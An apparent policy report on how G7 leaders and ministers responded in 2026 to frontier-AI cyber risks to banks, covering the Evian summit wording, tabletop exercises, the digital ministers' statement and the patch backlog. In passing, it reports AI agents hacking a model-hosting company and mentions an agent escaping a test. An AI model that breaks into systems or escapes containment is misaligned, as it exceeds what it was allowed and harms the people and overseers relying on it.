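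The leaders cited the rapid progress of frontier models as their reason. But they did not mention attacks, software flaws or Mythos, and they used the word "cyber" only when describing the bodies that should do the work. A reader who had never heard of Mythos could easily think their paragraph was about AI and the economy.

The leaders also made no promises of their own on AI. They wrote that they "ask" the ministers and experts and "encourage" the agencies. They used the phrases "we intend to continue our efforts" and "remain committed" only in the sentence on quantum technologies.

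The line about cybersecurity agencies contains the paragraph's only new idea about defence, but it is also the vaguest line. Financial authorities and cybersecurity agencies meet separately. They have good reason to talk, because the authorities know which payments must not stop and the agencies know more about flaws in the software that carries them. The leaders referred to "existing" groups, which made clear that they were not creating a new one, but they did not say which institutions they meant or whether the agencies should attend meetings of the Cyber Expert Group.

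### What changed between May and June

The finance ministers' May communiqué covered AI in two paragraphs, one on cybersecurity and one on AI in finance generally. The leaders combined parts of both.

| Subject | Finance ministers, 19 May | Leaders, 17 June | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information sharing and best practices | Cyber Expert Group, "where appropriate" | Cyber Expert Group, "as appropriate" | Almost none |
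| Reason for that work | "recent developments regarding frontier AI models" | The same phrase, with "artificial intelligence" in full | None |
| Who discusses AI | Experts from ministries, central banks, supervisors and financial firms | Ministers and governors, with supervisors, financial firms and technology companies | Higher level; technology companies added |
| Scope of the discussion | AI "in the financial sector" | AI, "including in the financial sector" | Wider |
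| Economic effects | "productivity and employment" | "productivity and labour markets" | Reworded |
| Map of AI's cyber risks and opportunities | Under way in the Cyber Expert Group | No mention | Dropped |
| Shared response to attacks | "committed to take actions" | No mention | Dropped |
| Incident management and threat assessments | Tasks for the Cyber Expert Group | No mention | Dropped |
| G7 dashboard on AI | Update in November | No mention | Dropped |
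| National cybersecurity agencies | No mention | Encouragement to talk more | Added |

The map is the most important omission because it was the clearest product in the ministers' pledge and would at least have forced the experts to write down which dangers they considered serious. The leaders did not cancel it, and the communiqué still applied, so the experts could finish the work they had begun without new permission. But a finance ministry that wanted to neglect the map could now point out that the leaders had not asked for it.

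The leaders also left out the ministers' commitment to strengthen "shared response capabilities", which reflected one of Katayama's three requests in Paris. The other two, prompt repair of flaws and access to frontier models, were not in the ministers' communiqué, and the leaders did not add them.

The leaders also went further than the ministers, who in May had only welcomed a discussion among experts. The leaders asked the ministers and governors to hold the discussion themselves. Ministers can settle questions that experts cannot, such as who should have access to a restricted model.

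Bringing in the technology companies was probably the most useful change. A company like Anthropic knows what its next model can do months before any bank supervisor does, and it may be the first to know about flaws the model has found. Japan had already included Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in its own working group. The leaders may have been following that example, but there is no public evidence of this.

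The wider scope could work against the banks, because a meeting on AI, growth and jobs could easily leave little time for cybersecurity. On the summit's opening day, the news site Briefs (2026) quoted a draft in which the risks of AI arose "notably in the financial sector". The final text had "including" instead of "notably", which puts slightly less weight on finance. The ministers had already mentioned productivity and employment in May.

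### Owners, but no dates

The leaders mostly said only who should act. Their request would be easier to follow up if they had also set out what each party has to do, by when, with what money, and whom to report to afterwards.

| Request | Owner | Product | Deadline | Money | Duty to report back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discuss AI further | Finance ministers and central bank governors | None | None | None | None |
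| Share information and identify best practices | Cyber Expert Group | Best practices, with no promise to publish them | None | None | None |
| Hold more dialogue | Cybersecurity agencies and "relevant institutions", without names | None | None | None | None |

The ministers could fulfil their part by putting AI on the agenda of one more meeting. The Cyber Expert Group has more to do, but only "as appropriate", so it can decide how much. The agencies could probably fulfil their part just by talking to one another.

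This was not unusual for Evian. Kirton found 172 commitments in the nine documents and a precise deadline in only eight of them. But the leaders were much more exact about critical minerals. They aimed to depend on any single outside supplier for less than 60% of their rare earths and permanent magnets by 2030, according to the text quoted in *2026 Evian Summit Goals Set and Met* (van Nieuwstadt and Goheen, 2026). President Emmanuel Macron told reporters that the declaration on minerals also covered 195 projects worth €64 billion (Macron, 2026, *Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron, President of the Republic*). G7 governments had been working on minerals since at least the previous summit, whereas Anthropic had announced Mythos only ten weeks before Evian.

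Press reports made the leaders' paragraph on AI sound firmer than it was. Techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026), a Reuters report, said the leaders would task officials with "assessing" how frontier models could affect financial stability, productivity and labour markets. MLex's *G7 leaders urge financial regulator coordination to tackle AI risks* (2026) had the ministers "examining" the opportunities and risks. The leaders had written "discuss", and a discussion, unlike an assessment, need not produce a finding. The phrase "financial stability" also does not appear in the AI paragraph. The leaders used it in the part of the statement about trade imbalances.

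These inaccuracies are small, and reporters have to compress. But both reports erred in the same direction as Jiji Press did in May, when it left out "where appropriate". Readers who saw only the headlines would have thought the G7 had ordered a study.

Jiji's report from the end of the summit, which Adnkronos carried as *G7 Leaders Agree to Cooperate in Crude Oil Transportation* (2026), opened with the Strait of Hormuz. This was a fair choice, because the United States and Iran had just announced a deal to end their war, and the price of oil affected far more people that week than the work of the Cyber Expert Group.

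### AI and cyber risk in the other Evian documents

The leaders issued eight other documents. Two of them address AI or cybercrime, but neither adds any protection for banks against AI-assisted attacks.

The G7 leaders wrote most about AI in their call for a safer digital space for minors. They recognised that chatbots can harm children's well-being and wanted companies to provide safe default settings, parental controls and ways to check a user's age. They also called for better ways to tell real images from synthetic ones. They asked their ministers to meet regularly and assess progress by the end of the year, but set no such deadline for the finance ministers.

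The same text supports shared data, impartial evaluations and "common standards" for assessing AI models, which the leaders wrote were meant to "objectively evaluate impact on minors' safety". Bitter nevertheless quotes it as a general agreement on AI, and uses it to argue that the summit made up in substance for its small number of digital commitments. A standard for measuring whether a chatbot harms teenagers is worth having, but a central bank could not use it to find out whether a model can break into a payment system.

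In their statement on geopolitical issues, the G7 leaders repeated that they needed to deal jointly with North Korea's cryptocurrency thefts and cybercrimes, but they did not mention AI or say what they would do.

The remaining six documents cover cancer, Ebola, development partnerships, critical minerals, migrant smuggling and drug trafficking. Kirton lists no AI commitments in any of them.

Macron made the most ambitious promise on AI orally, when he announced a platform for common standards at his closing press conference. Its members would also share what they learned about cybersecurity, and Macron said that this was "exactly what we have agreed upon". The leaders put none of this in their statement on growth. They may well have agreed to it, but the public has only Macron's word for that, just as it has only Katayama's account of what the others accepted at the Paris meeting. Macron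 also spoke of "a number of democracies", so he was not necessarily committing the whole G7. He did not mention the Cyber Expert Group or attacks on banks in his opening remarks.

### Did the finance ministers write the paragraph?

The leaders' text clearly copies its sentence about the Cyber Expert Group from the ministers' communiqué. It lists the same two tasks in the same order, with the same escape clause and the same explanation. The request for further discussion also follows the communiqué closely, including the phrases "emerging opportunities" and "potential risks". On quantum technologies, the leaders cite a report by a group of G7 central banks, and the ministers had welcomed the same report in May.

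The timing supports this. The draft that Briefs quoted was circulating on 15 June, two days before the leaders had lunch with the heads of the AI companies, so the lunch can have led to a few late changes at most.

Copying shows where the words came from, but not why the leaders used them. The leaders' personal representatives, known as sherpas, usually negotiate the statements over months with help from several ministries. In his closing remarks, Macron thanked the sherpas and negotiators from his own office, the foreign ministry and the ministry for the economy and finance. Officials from the finance ministry had also prepared the Paris meeting, so the same people may have worked on both texts. If so, the ministry had influence at Evian without the finance ministers having to persuade anyone.

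It is also hard to rule out that the sherpas reused the sentence simply because all seven governments had accepted it a month earlier. Agreed wording was especially useful that week because the United States had just cut its allies off from Anthropic's newest models, and a new sentence about AI and security could have reopened the argument over access.

The digital ministers also worked on AI before the summit, and their May declaration listed secure AI as its first priority. They had trouble agreeing on some subjects, including AI's effect on energy. CP24's *Digital G7 reaches limited deal on child protection, AI energy impact* (2026) reported that the United States resisted language on that effect, and that the ministers ended up mentioning only how much energy AI consumes. At Evian the leaders welcomed the digital ministers' principles on child safety by name. They also credited the finance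 ministers for their work on trade imbalances, but not for their work on AI.

The encouragement to cybersecurity agencies has no equivalent in the finance ministers' communiqué. It may have come from the agencies themselves, which had published their own declaration a week before the summit, or just as easily from a sherpa who noticed that two groups were working on similar problems. No public document shows the origin of either the encouragement or the decision to include technology companies.

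Japan, at least, continued to press the issue of AI cyber risks with other leaders. At the lunch, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi spoke of the "serious risks" of frontier AI and the importance of cybersecurity in finance, telecommunications and electricity, according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan's *Working Lunch on "Ensuring Safe, Rapid, and Efficient AI Adoption"* (2026). She also promoted Japanese investment in AI, the free flow of data and a future AI summit in Japan.

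The finance ministers therefore supplied one of the three requests almost word for word and most of the material for another. They did well at shaping the text, but less well if the purpose was to produce something new by the summit. Nothing in the paragraph looks like the result of the month of intensive work that Katayama had promised. The experts may have made progress in private, but the leaders mainly asked the finance officials to continue work that the officials had said in May was already under way.

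### What the G7 Research Group made of the summit

The leaders at Evian made no commitments on AI apart from ten on the safety of minors, according to Kirton, who writes the overall summit assessments for the University of Toronto's G7 Research Group. He still gave the summit an A−, which on his scale means a strong performance.

His conclusion depends on what counts as a commitment. The Global Governance Program's *Compliance Coding Manual for International Institutional Commitments* (2026) sets five conditions. The leaders must make the promise together, and it must concern the future, bind them politically, be precise enough to measure, and be distinct from the other promises in the text. Whether a statement qualifies depends largely on its verb. "Commit", "agree" and "pledge" count, "encourage" and "support" sometimes count, and "welcome" and "urge" normally do not.

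By this standard, leaders who "ask" a group of experts to share information "as appropriate" have not promised much. The count is still partly a matter of judgement. In his first assessment, published the day after the summit, Kirton counted 182 commitments, including 21 in the statement on growth. By the end of July he had reduced the total to 172 and the number in the growth statement to 16. He classifies all 16 as macroeconomic, so these may include a sentence or two from the paragraph on AI.

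His colleagues Van Nieuwstadt and Goheen were more generous. They compared the leaders' texts with goals that the group's analysts had chosen before the summit. The analysts gave the leaders a B on the goal of strengthening international cooperation on assessing and reducing AI risk, citing the request to finance ministers and the encouragement to cybersecurity agencies. That grade seems too high, because neither the request nor the encouragement requires anyone to assess a risk. The analysts also matched the request to finance ministers with a goal about retraining workers to use AI, and gave the leaders a C− on it. The leaders had mentioned labour markets but not training.

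The leaders scored 72%, a B−, on the digital economy as a whole. The child-safety text and the sentence on quantum technologies raised the average. The leaders failed on foreign interference, which in *2026 Evian Summit Goals Set* (Goheen and Van Nieuwstadt, 2026) included cooperation against cyberattacks.

Japan received 87%, the highest score of any member, but this does not show that Katayama succeeded, because the analysts listed no goals on AI or cybersecurity for Japan. They chose the goals themselves from speeches and official statements, and Japan's covered subjects such as Iran's nuclear programme and critical minerals.

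The average across all subjects was only 64%, much lower than an A−, because the two grades measure different things. Kirton gives credit for attendance, the number of documents and commitments, and even the 19 compliments he counted in the texts. His grade largely measures how active and united the G7 was, and is little evidence of whether it dealt well with a particular problem.

### Do G7 members keep their digital promises?

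They usually do, according to the same researchers. Before the summit, Nancy Scott, the group's legal director, counted 332 commitments on digital subjects, including AI and quantum technologies, since the G7 began, in *G7 performance on artificial intelligence, information technology and digitalisation*. The first on AI came in 2018. In 2025 the leaders made a record 70 on digital subjects, about two-thirds of them on AI. Kirton noted that they did not reaffirm any of these at Evian.

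The group had checked 22 of the 332. In the second part of the review, published in the summit magazine *G7 France*, Scott put average compliance at 74%, slightly below the 78% for all subjects. Recent results were higher, at 97% for 2023, 94% for 2024, and 83% for 2025 as of that December. These figures are best treated as rough, because the lowest year she gives is 72%, barely below the average.

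The United Kingdom scored highest, at 90%. The United States, France and Germany each scored 76%. Japan, which pushed hardest in Paris for action on AI, had the second-lowest score, at 71%, and Italy had the lowest, at 51%.

These numbers are limited reassurance for a bank. Scott does not give a separate figure for cybersecurity, and compliance means only that governments did what they promised, which is easy when they promised only to talk. If the finance ministers discuss AI twice before the next summit, they will have done what the leaders asked, even if no bank repairs its software faster.

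### The case for modest wording

Before the summit, Scott had recommended that the leaders require compatible reporting systems for high-risk AI and recognise each other's security standards, but they did neither. The harshest criticism of Evian was about trade. Soumaya Keynes of the Financial Times, quoted by Kirton, called the leaders "utterly predictable" for passing the problem of imbalances to the G20. Euronews (2026) also complained that the leaders had called for coordinated action on imbalances without saying what that action would be. The vagueness on AI was fairly typical of the statement, which was also vague on imbalances, the subject France had put first.

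Kirton's explanation is mostly political. The United States has the leading AI companies, and its government had not yet decided what common G7 rules it could accept after Mythos. Macron had also designed the summit to keep the group united and President Trump there until the end. A paragraph with real obligations might have failed, leaving the leaders with nothing on frontier AI and finance.

Other arguments for modest commitments are stronger than the one based on Trump's mood. Supervisors cannot share the details of an unrepaired flaw in public, so some of the most valuable cooperation would never appear in a leaders' statement. Frontier models also change so fast that a detailed measure written for Mythos in June could be out of date by the autumn. Members may also be more likely to act on small promises. Dobson's review of the G7's development promises in *G7 France* found that members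 most consistently kept those that were cheap and within the leaders' direct control. Sharing information among existing groups fits that description, although the pattern may not carry over from development aid to cybersecurity.

These arguments justify leaving out technical detail and perhaps the question of access, but not a deadline. On the same day, the leaders asked other ministers to assess progress on child safety by the end of the year. They could have asked the Cyber Expert Group for a confidential report by then. That would have taken almost no effort, exposed no bank's weaknesses, and left Washington free to decide later who could use its models.

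## What have G7 ministers done since the summit?

Since the Evian summit, the finance ministers' main step on AI and cyberattacks has been to plan tabletop exercises, in which officials talk through a simulated AI-driven attack on the financial system. Satsuki Katayama announced on 16 October that the G7 would hold them, but as of 17 October officials had given no date. On 20 October the G7's digital ministers discussed creating a high-level group to coordinate work on frontier AI but did not decide to set one up.

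### The August meeting in Asheville

The G7's finance calendar listed a meeting in the United States on 31 August and 1 September. On those days the finance ministers and central bank governors of the G20, a larger group that includes China, India and Russia, met in Asheville, North Carolina. The G7 ministers may have met separately there, but they do not appear to have issued their own statement.

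According to CADE Project's *G20 supports digital innovation while calling for stronger safeguards* (2026), G20 ministers and governors supported investment in AI and computing to raise productivity, provided that countries managed the risks to finance and other sectors. They said AI could improve cyber resilience, and that central banks may need to account for the changes it brings.

As chair of the Financial Stability Board (FSB), Andrew Bailey had written to them about the danger. According to the FSB (2026), he called on authorities to support the safe and responsible release of models. He wanted financial institutions to be able to respond to and recover from an attack, and to make sure that their most important suppliers were also resilient.

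Most G7 finance ministers can do little about the release of AI models, because the leading companies are American and answer mainly to the US government. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent is the exception, because President Trump's June order gave his department a role in the framework for releasing frontier models.

Bailey also worried about investors who had borrowed heavily to buy shares and bonds. He wrote that their debts, combined with high prices and optimism about AI, could make a fall in the markets worse. This risk is separate from hacking, but a cyberattack during such a fall would hit banks and investors when they were already short of cash.

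The leaders had asked their finance ministers to "further discuss" AI. The G20 meeting in Asheville arguably counts as such a discussion, because every G7 country belongs to the G20. But a meeting that includes China and Russia is a poor place to compare weaknesses in Western banks.

### What the ministers agreed in Bangkok

The G7 finance ministers and central bank governors met on their own in Bangkok on 15 October, during the week of the IMF's annual meeting. The IMF had warned that an AI-enabled attack could damage confidence in markets, according to The Business Index's *G7 Will Rehearse AI Attacks on Banks* (2026).

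Katayama announced the exercises the next day. Colliander, citing Reuters, reported that the ministers had decided on them at the meeting and that they would test how well the financial system copes with AI-driven attacks. EconoTimes' *G7 Plans Tabletop Exercises on Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2026) says the G7 planned the exercises because financial services are increasingly digital and interconnected.

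France, which chaired the meeting, was vaguer. The Italian news agency Radiocor, in *G7: comunicato, discussioni su rischi AI per settore finanziario* (2026), quoted a statement from the French presidency saying that the ministers and governors had discussed how frontier models affect cyber risks in finance and how to strengthen their collective preparedness. Radiocor wrote that this partly confirmed a leak in the Financial Times about possible tabletop exercises. That is a fair reading, since "preparedness" could include exercises, but the quoted sentence doesn't show that the ministers had agreed to hold any.

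Other reports differed on how far the plan had got. Sellers (2026) reported in *G7 to war-game AI cyberattacks on banks as regulators sound systemic alarm* that the ministers had signed off on the exercises. The Russian newspaper Kommersant wrote in *Страны G7 проведут ИИ-стресс-тесты для банков* (2026) that the ministers were still discussing how to run them. Both could be right, since ministers often approve an idea and leave the design to officials.

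In Paris in May, Katayama had also told reporters more than the G7 had put in writing. In October, though, the Financial Times had heard about the exercises as well, so the plan probably does not rest on her word alone. But the official text from Bangkok carries less weight than the May communiqué, because it came from France as chair, whereas every member had agreed to the communiqué.

The announcement also shows a change in Katayama's emphasis. In July she had wanted the G7 to discuss criteria for deciding which flaws to repair first. She told Jiji Press that banks should identify critical areas beforehand, such as measures against deposit outflows and money laundering. Banks could have used such criteria to decide what to work on, whereas an exercise mainly teaches its participants. But an exercise would also help set priorities, because officials who rehearse a run on deposits would find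 out which systems a bank most needs to keep working.

### What the exercises are meant to test

Press reports differ on the purpose of the exercises. According to Radiocor's summary, the Financial Times wrote that the exercises would assess how dangerous frontier AI agents are, but a tabletop exercise cannot do that. Officials can use one to decide what to do if a model breaks into a payment system. Finding out whether a model could break in requires running it against a test network, as the British AI Security Institute did with Mythos. Colliander's description is more plausible, because talking through a crisis can reveal problems such as nobody knowing who should call the cloud provider.

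Kommersant called the exercises "AI stress tests", which could also mislead. In banking, a stress test usually calculates whether a bank has enough capital to survive a recession, which a tabletop exercise does not do. Supervisors may order a bank that does badly in a stress test to raise more capital.

Sellers, who writes for the insurance industry, compared the scenarios that the ministers plan to rehearse to the cyber catastrophes that insurers have modelled for years. Insurers typically model the failure of a large cloud provider, or malicious software that spreads through a program thousands of companies use, because either would produce many claims at once. If the comparison holds, the organisers can borrow much of their scenario from insurers' models. The comparison also suggests that the G7 is preparing for familiar disasters that AI makes faster or more likely, which is how the IMF's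 experts described the danger in May.

### How they would differ from the May exercise

The G7 Cyber Expert Group finished a cross-border exercise five months before the Bangkok meeting. The new exercises would differ from it mostly in subject.

| | May 2026 exercise | Exercises announced in October |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario | Large cyberattack across all G7 jurisdictions | AI-driven attacks on the financial system |
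| Role of AI | Not mentioned | The reason for holding them |
| Format | Simulation of a joint response | Tabletop |
| Number | One | More than one |
| Date | Ended 18 May | None announced by 17 October |

The difference in format is probably small. The Bank of Canada's *G7 2026 Cross-Border Coordination Exercise (CBCE)* (2026) describes the May event as a series of "sessions", and officials may have spent most of them talking too.

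Officials would face different decisions in an exercise built around AI. In an ordinary exercise, they learn that attackers have hit certain banks, then work out whom to tell and how to keep payments running. If a model had found hundreds of flaws in software that all the banks use, the authorities might have to act before any attack took place. They would have to decide which repairs were most urgent and whether banks should shut down services as a precaution, as Japan's guidance allows. If Japan closed its cash machines and Germany did not, customers in both countries would want to know why. The authorities might also need help from the company that made the model, and no earlier G7 exercise is known to have rehearsed that.

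The value of the exercises will depend partly on who takes part. Private companies did in 2024, and a bank knows, as a finance ministry does not, how long it takes to install a fix in a payment system at the end of the month. The organisers will also have to decide how much of the results to share. They kept the lessons of the May exercise to themselves, so banks that did not take part could not learn from them. They have good reason to keep the details of any weakness secret, but they could publish a short, general list of what went wrong.

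Colliander reported that the financial supervisor in Sweden, which is not in the G7, had begun an in-depth review of how banks and insurers protect themselves. Such a review is more direct than a tabletop exercise because it examines the defences a firm actually has, which officials in an exercise have to assume.

The leaders had asked the Cyber Expert Group to share information and identify best practices. Neither of the documents it published on 31 July is about frontier AI. Outsiders can't easily tell how much it has done since, because it may keep its map of AI's cyber risks private, and its members may share warnings about particular flaws only with each other.

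### The digital ministers on AI security

The G7's digital ministers produced its most detailed text on frontier AI since the summit, though the leaders had not mentioned them in their paragraph on AI and finance. France hosted the ministers' online meeting on 20 October to follow up on the Evian summit and their own meeting in May. They discussed AI security and the protection of minors. The five guest countries (Brazil, Egypt, India, Kenya and South Korea) joined only for the discussion on protecting minors.

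France issued a chair's statement on AI security. *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明* (Akinai, 2026) describes it in detail, using the Japanese government's provisional translation. The statement's opening is based partly on the ministers' May declaration and lists the same benefits of AI in the same order, from productivity and public services to science and healthcare.

The section on risks is broader than anything the finance ministers had published. It divides the risks of frontier models into two kinds:

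- **Problems with the models themselves.** These include weak cybersecurity and unintended behaviour that could lead to people losing control of a model.
- **Misuse.** Criminals or hostile states could use the models for cyberattacks, or to develop chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

In their declaration, which Cybersecitalia (2026) published, the national cybersecurity agencies had already warned that weak security could let attackers poison a model, tamper with the software it depends on or steal sensitive data from it. A bank that uses AI to detect fraud would have to guard against all of these attacks, as well as against an attacker with a model like Mythos.

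The ministers discussed what AI companies could do to find and reduce risks at every stage of development, including before releasing a model. A closely related question had divided the allies in June, when Washington pulled two models after their release. But according to Akinai, the ministers discussed only measures that companies could take, and the statement describes cooperation with developers as voluntary.

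The statement also calls for a coordinated approach to sharing information about risks and incidents involving frontier models. The finance ministers had promised to share information about cyberattacks "where appropriate". The digital ministers' statement covers more than cyberattacks, because an incident could be an AI agent escaping from a test as well as a criminal breaking into a bank. Neither text specifies how quickly a government should warn the others.

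The digital ministers preferred to rely on existing institutions. The statement names an international network for measuring and evaluating advanced AI, several standards bodies, an OECD working party, and the reporting framework of the Hiroshima AI Process, which Japan started during its G7 presidency in 2023. Under the framework, AI developers voluntarily report how they follow an international code of conduct. In April 2025, 19 organisations published reports, and by October 2026 the number had risen to 31, while the number of Japanese organisations stayed at seven.

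The reports make it easier to compare how developers manage risk in general, but they are much less useful to a bank that needs to learn quickly about a flaw in its payment software.

At the October meeting, France proposed an international platform for scientific cooperation on online risks to minors, not for the common AI standards that President Emmanuel Macron had promised at Evian. On AI security, the chair's statement leans towards existing standards bodies.

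### The proposed high-level group

The digital ministers considered several ways to strengthen coordination within the G7. One was a dedicated high-level group that would connect the different tracks, including during serious, fast-moving incidents involving a frontier model. Akinai stresses that the ministers have not decided to create the group. The statement says only that members explored options, including this one.

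A footnote in the statement shows why somebody thought such a group might help. Four existing G7 groups already deal with parts of the problem:

| Group | Members | Track |
|---|---|---|
| Digital and Technology Working Group | Not described in the statement | Digital |
| Cybersecurity Working Group | National cybersecurity agencies | Separate group |
| Cyber Expert Group | Cyber specialists from financial authorities | Finance |
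| Ise-Shima Cyber Group | Not described in the statement | Foreign affairs |

If a frontier model helped a hostile state attack a payment system, the financial authorities and cybersecurity agencies would share the response with the digital ministries, which deal with the AI companies, and the foreign ministries, which would have to decide whether to accuse the attacker publicly. Under the present arrangement, these four groups of officials could spend the first day of the crisis briefing their own ministers.

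This comes closest to answering the leaders' request for more dialogue between cybersecurity agencies and existing G7 groups. The leaders had not named the groups, but the footnote lists them. Some of this dialogue had begun before the leaders asked for it. In May, the digital ministers wrote that the agencies' work had informed their own discussions of AI.

A high-level group would also have a drawback, because senior officials have little time and a fifth group could become one more meeting to prepare for. It would be most useful if it had the authority to settle disputes between ministries in a crisis and otherwise did not intervene. Akinai points out that Japan would first have to decide how its own ministries would work together in such a group, and the other members would presumably have to do the same.

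### Canada's technology stability board

Canada wants a more ambitious institution. In September Prime Minister Mark Carney suggested an AI safety board modelled on the Financial Stability Board. Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, discussed the idea with G7 counterparts on 22 September, according to L'Écho de Laval's *Le G7 travaille à mettre en place un organisme* (2026). Solomon called it a "technology stability board" and said it would evaluate AI models before their release to make sure they were fit for purpose.

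Public alarm about AI had grown over the summer, partly because OpenAI had revealed that its agents had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. But the G7 had not agreed to anything. The headline in L'Écho de Laval said the G7 was working to set up the new body, but the article said nobody had yet created or announced one. The Canadian Press' *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026) more carefully attributed the claim to Solomon.

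The comparison with the Financial Stability Board is limited because that board can do much of its work with information that central banks and supervisors already collect. To evaluate an unreleased model, the new board would need the company to hand it over or let outsiders test it, and the American government might object. A board that could only make recommendations, like the Financial Stability Board, would not solve that problem. Still, the new board could warn banks about a model before criminals had a chance to use it, which the G7's financial experts cannot do.

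The idea had not advanced much by December. On December 3, Solomon told reporters at a cybersecurity conference in Ottawa that something had to be set up very quickly (Karadeglija, 2026, *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*).

### Foreign ministers and competition authorities

The leaders gave foreign ministers no task on AI and finance, although the Ise-Shima Cyber Group belongs to the foreign ministers' track. When the foreign ministers met in Paris on 9 and 10 November, they gave priority to Ukraine. Their *Joint declaration following the G7 Foreign Ministers Meeting in Paris* (France Diplomatie, 2026) condemned Russian strikes on shipping in the Black Sea and expressed solidarity with Ukrainians over "malicious hybrid activities", a term that usually covers sabotage, disinformation and cyberattacks.

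The ministers also wrote that, as they had pledged at the Evian summit, they "took stock of progress" on supplying Ukraine with air defences and long-range weapons. The leaders had not asked for a similar review of the work on AI and banks.

In early December France hosted the G7's competition authorities for a summit on the key inputs into AI, according to the Autorité de la concurrence's *G7 French Presidency hosts Competition Summit regarding key inputs into Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The digital ministers had said in May that it would cover computing power, data, energy and talent. Control of these inputs affects banks' security only indirectly. If a few companies control them, banks will have few AI suppliers to choose from, and more banks will depend on the same ones.

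### The American presidency in 2027

The United States takes over the G7 presidency in January 2027. Francis Brooke's remark in July about closer cooperation through the Cyber Expert Group appears to be the clearest public US statement about plans for financial cybersecurity during that presidency. He did not mention frontier AI or promise a particular exercise.

Officials had not set a date for the tabletop exercises by mid-October, and the French presidency ends in December, so the exercises could easily take place under the US presidency that follows. The handover need not delay them, because the US Treasury already co-chairs the Cyber Expert Group. But the group will have to keep to its new plan for more frequent exercises, since at the old pace the next one would not take place until 2028.

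Access to the models may be harder to discuss because the United States will both chair the meetings and decide whether foreign banks can use the best American models. Bessent could use the presidency to settle the question with his counterparts or leave it off the agenda.

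## Do information sharing and exercises match the threat to banks?

Information sharing and exercises match only part of the threat to banks. The G7's finance ministers promised in May to share more information, and in October they planned tabletop exercises. Sharing can get a warning from abroad to a bank sooner, and officials who have rehearsed together can respond faster. But neither repairs software, and Mythos alarmed the ministers because it could find flaws faster than people repair them.

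### The race between finding a flaw and repairing it

An attacker needs only one usable flaw. To close it in time, the defenders have to get through five steps:

1. Somebody finds the flaw, checks that it is real and tells the company that makes the software.
2. The company writes a patch and publishes it.
3. The bank works out which of its systems use the software.
4. The bank tests the patch on a copy of those systems.
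5. Managers approve the change, and staff install it when few customers are making payments, often at night or at the weekend.

AI has shortened the first step most. *When machines attack* (Yong 2026), a Bank for International Settlements paper, describes models that can find critical flaws and write working attacks on their own, so a sophisticated attack takes less skill, time and money. Old software gives less protection than it used to because, as Adrian and colleagues point out, models can find flaws in code written in programming languages that few human attackers know.

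The second step can help attackers too, because they can compare the program before and after the patch to see what the company changed.

The bank's own steps are harder to speed up. AI tools such as Google's CodeMender can write fixes, but someone still has to check that a fix won't, for example, stop salary payments. In *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026), published on 22 June, the heads of the Five Eyes cyber security agencies told organisations to patch faster. They were especially worried about "operational systems with long update cycles", a description that fits many payment systems.

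### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a bank starts with no unrepaired flaws, and its staff and suppliers find and repair 60 a month. Then a model like Mythos helps them find 100 a month. They can still repair only 60, so the backlog grows by 40 a month and reaches 240 after six months.

| Imaginary bank | Found per month | Repaired per month | Backlog after six months |
|---|---|---|---|
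| Before the model | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| With the model | 100 | 60 | 240 |
| With the model and earlier warnings from abroad | 100 | 60 | 240 |
| With the model and a joint exercise | 100 | 60 | 240 |
| With a better model that finds even more | 140 | 60 | 480 |
| With the first model and a larger repair team | 100 | 90 | 60 |

The backlog overstates the danger, because attackers never use most flaws. If another bank warns that attackers are exploiting three of the 240 flaws, the bank can repair those three first and be much safer by the end of the week, even though the total would barely change.

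The bank could also avoid a backlog by testing less. Suppose it repairs all 100 flaws a month, but one patch in 50 causes an outage. Over six months it would install 600 patches and cause 12 outages. If it tested carefully, it would install only 360 patches, but one in 180 would fail, causing two outages. Whether closing 240 more flaws justifies ten more outages depends on which flaws they are and how long the outages last.

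### What warnings and exercises can do

| Stage | Sharing information | Exercises |
|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws | Saves banks from searching for the same flaw twice | No direct effect |
| Choosing what to repair first | Shows which flaws attackers are using | Show which services matter most |
| Writing, testing and installing the repair | No direct effect | No direct effect |
| Containing an attack | Helps other banks block the same route | Help authorities decide what to shut down, and who tells whom |
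| Keeping customers' confidence | Gives authorities the same facts | Let authorities practise what to tell the public |

A warning has to arrive quickly to be useful. Adrian and colleagues cite the security company CrowdStrike, which found that in 2025 attackers took an average of 29 minutes to get from the first computer they broke into to others on the same network, 65% faster than a year earlier. CrowdStrike sells protection against such attacks, so its figures deserve some caution. But even if the true average were several hours, a message that needed approval from lawyers in two countries would probably come too late for the first victim, though it could still help other banks that use the same software. Sharing is therefore most valuable in the case that worries the IMF most, when one flaw exposes many institutions.

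Exercises are more useful once an attack has succeeded. In his August letter to the G20, Andrew Bailey, who chairs the Financial Stability Board (FSB), told financial firms and their technology suppliers to prepare for disruption at many firms at once. He also wanted firms to be able to restore their systems on empty machines ("bare metal"), Martin reported. Martin compared this with a worst case in the British government's National Risk Register, in which attackers overwrite the data on financial institutions' hard drives. Restoring the systems could take years, and customers who no longer trusted their account balances might withdraw their money. Officials who rehearsed that case might discover that nobody had decided how to lend to a bank that cannot prove what it owes. But they would still need the banks to have backups that the attackers could not reach.

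They may also have less time than in earlier crises. Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, warned on 16 November that AI agents could speed up runs on deposits, according to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026).

The Five Eyes cyber security agencies wrote that assumptions about cyber risk "can become outdated in months, not years". If the G7 keeps holding exercises two years apart, officials will probably rehearse an attack that no longer resembles the real ones, and a map of AI's risks will need revising before most banks have read it. But the agencies admitted that their recommended precautions were not new. These include disconnecting systems that do not need to be online, limiting who can use the critical ones and practising for a breach. Knowing whom to call abroad should also stay useful to officials for longer than any description of what the newest model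 can do.

### What the IMF found in October

The IMF published its *Global Financial Stability Report* on 13 October, two days before the G7 finance ministers met in Bangkok. Vamvakidis and Wu (2026) summarised its findings in *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks*. They wrote that in more than 70% of reported cases in 2026, software makers had almost no time to write a patch before attackers exploited the flaw. In 2021 the share was less than half as large, and software makers typically had close to 300 days.

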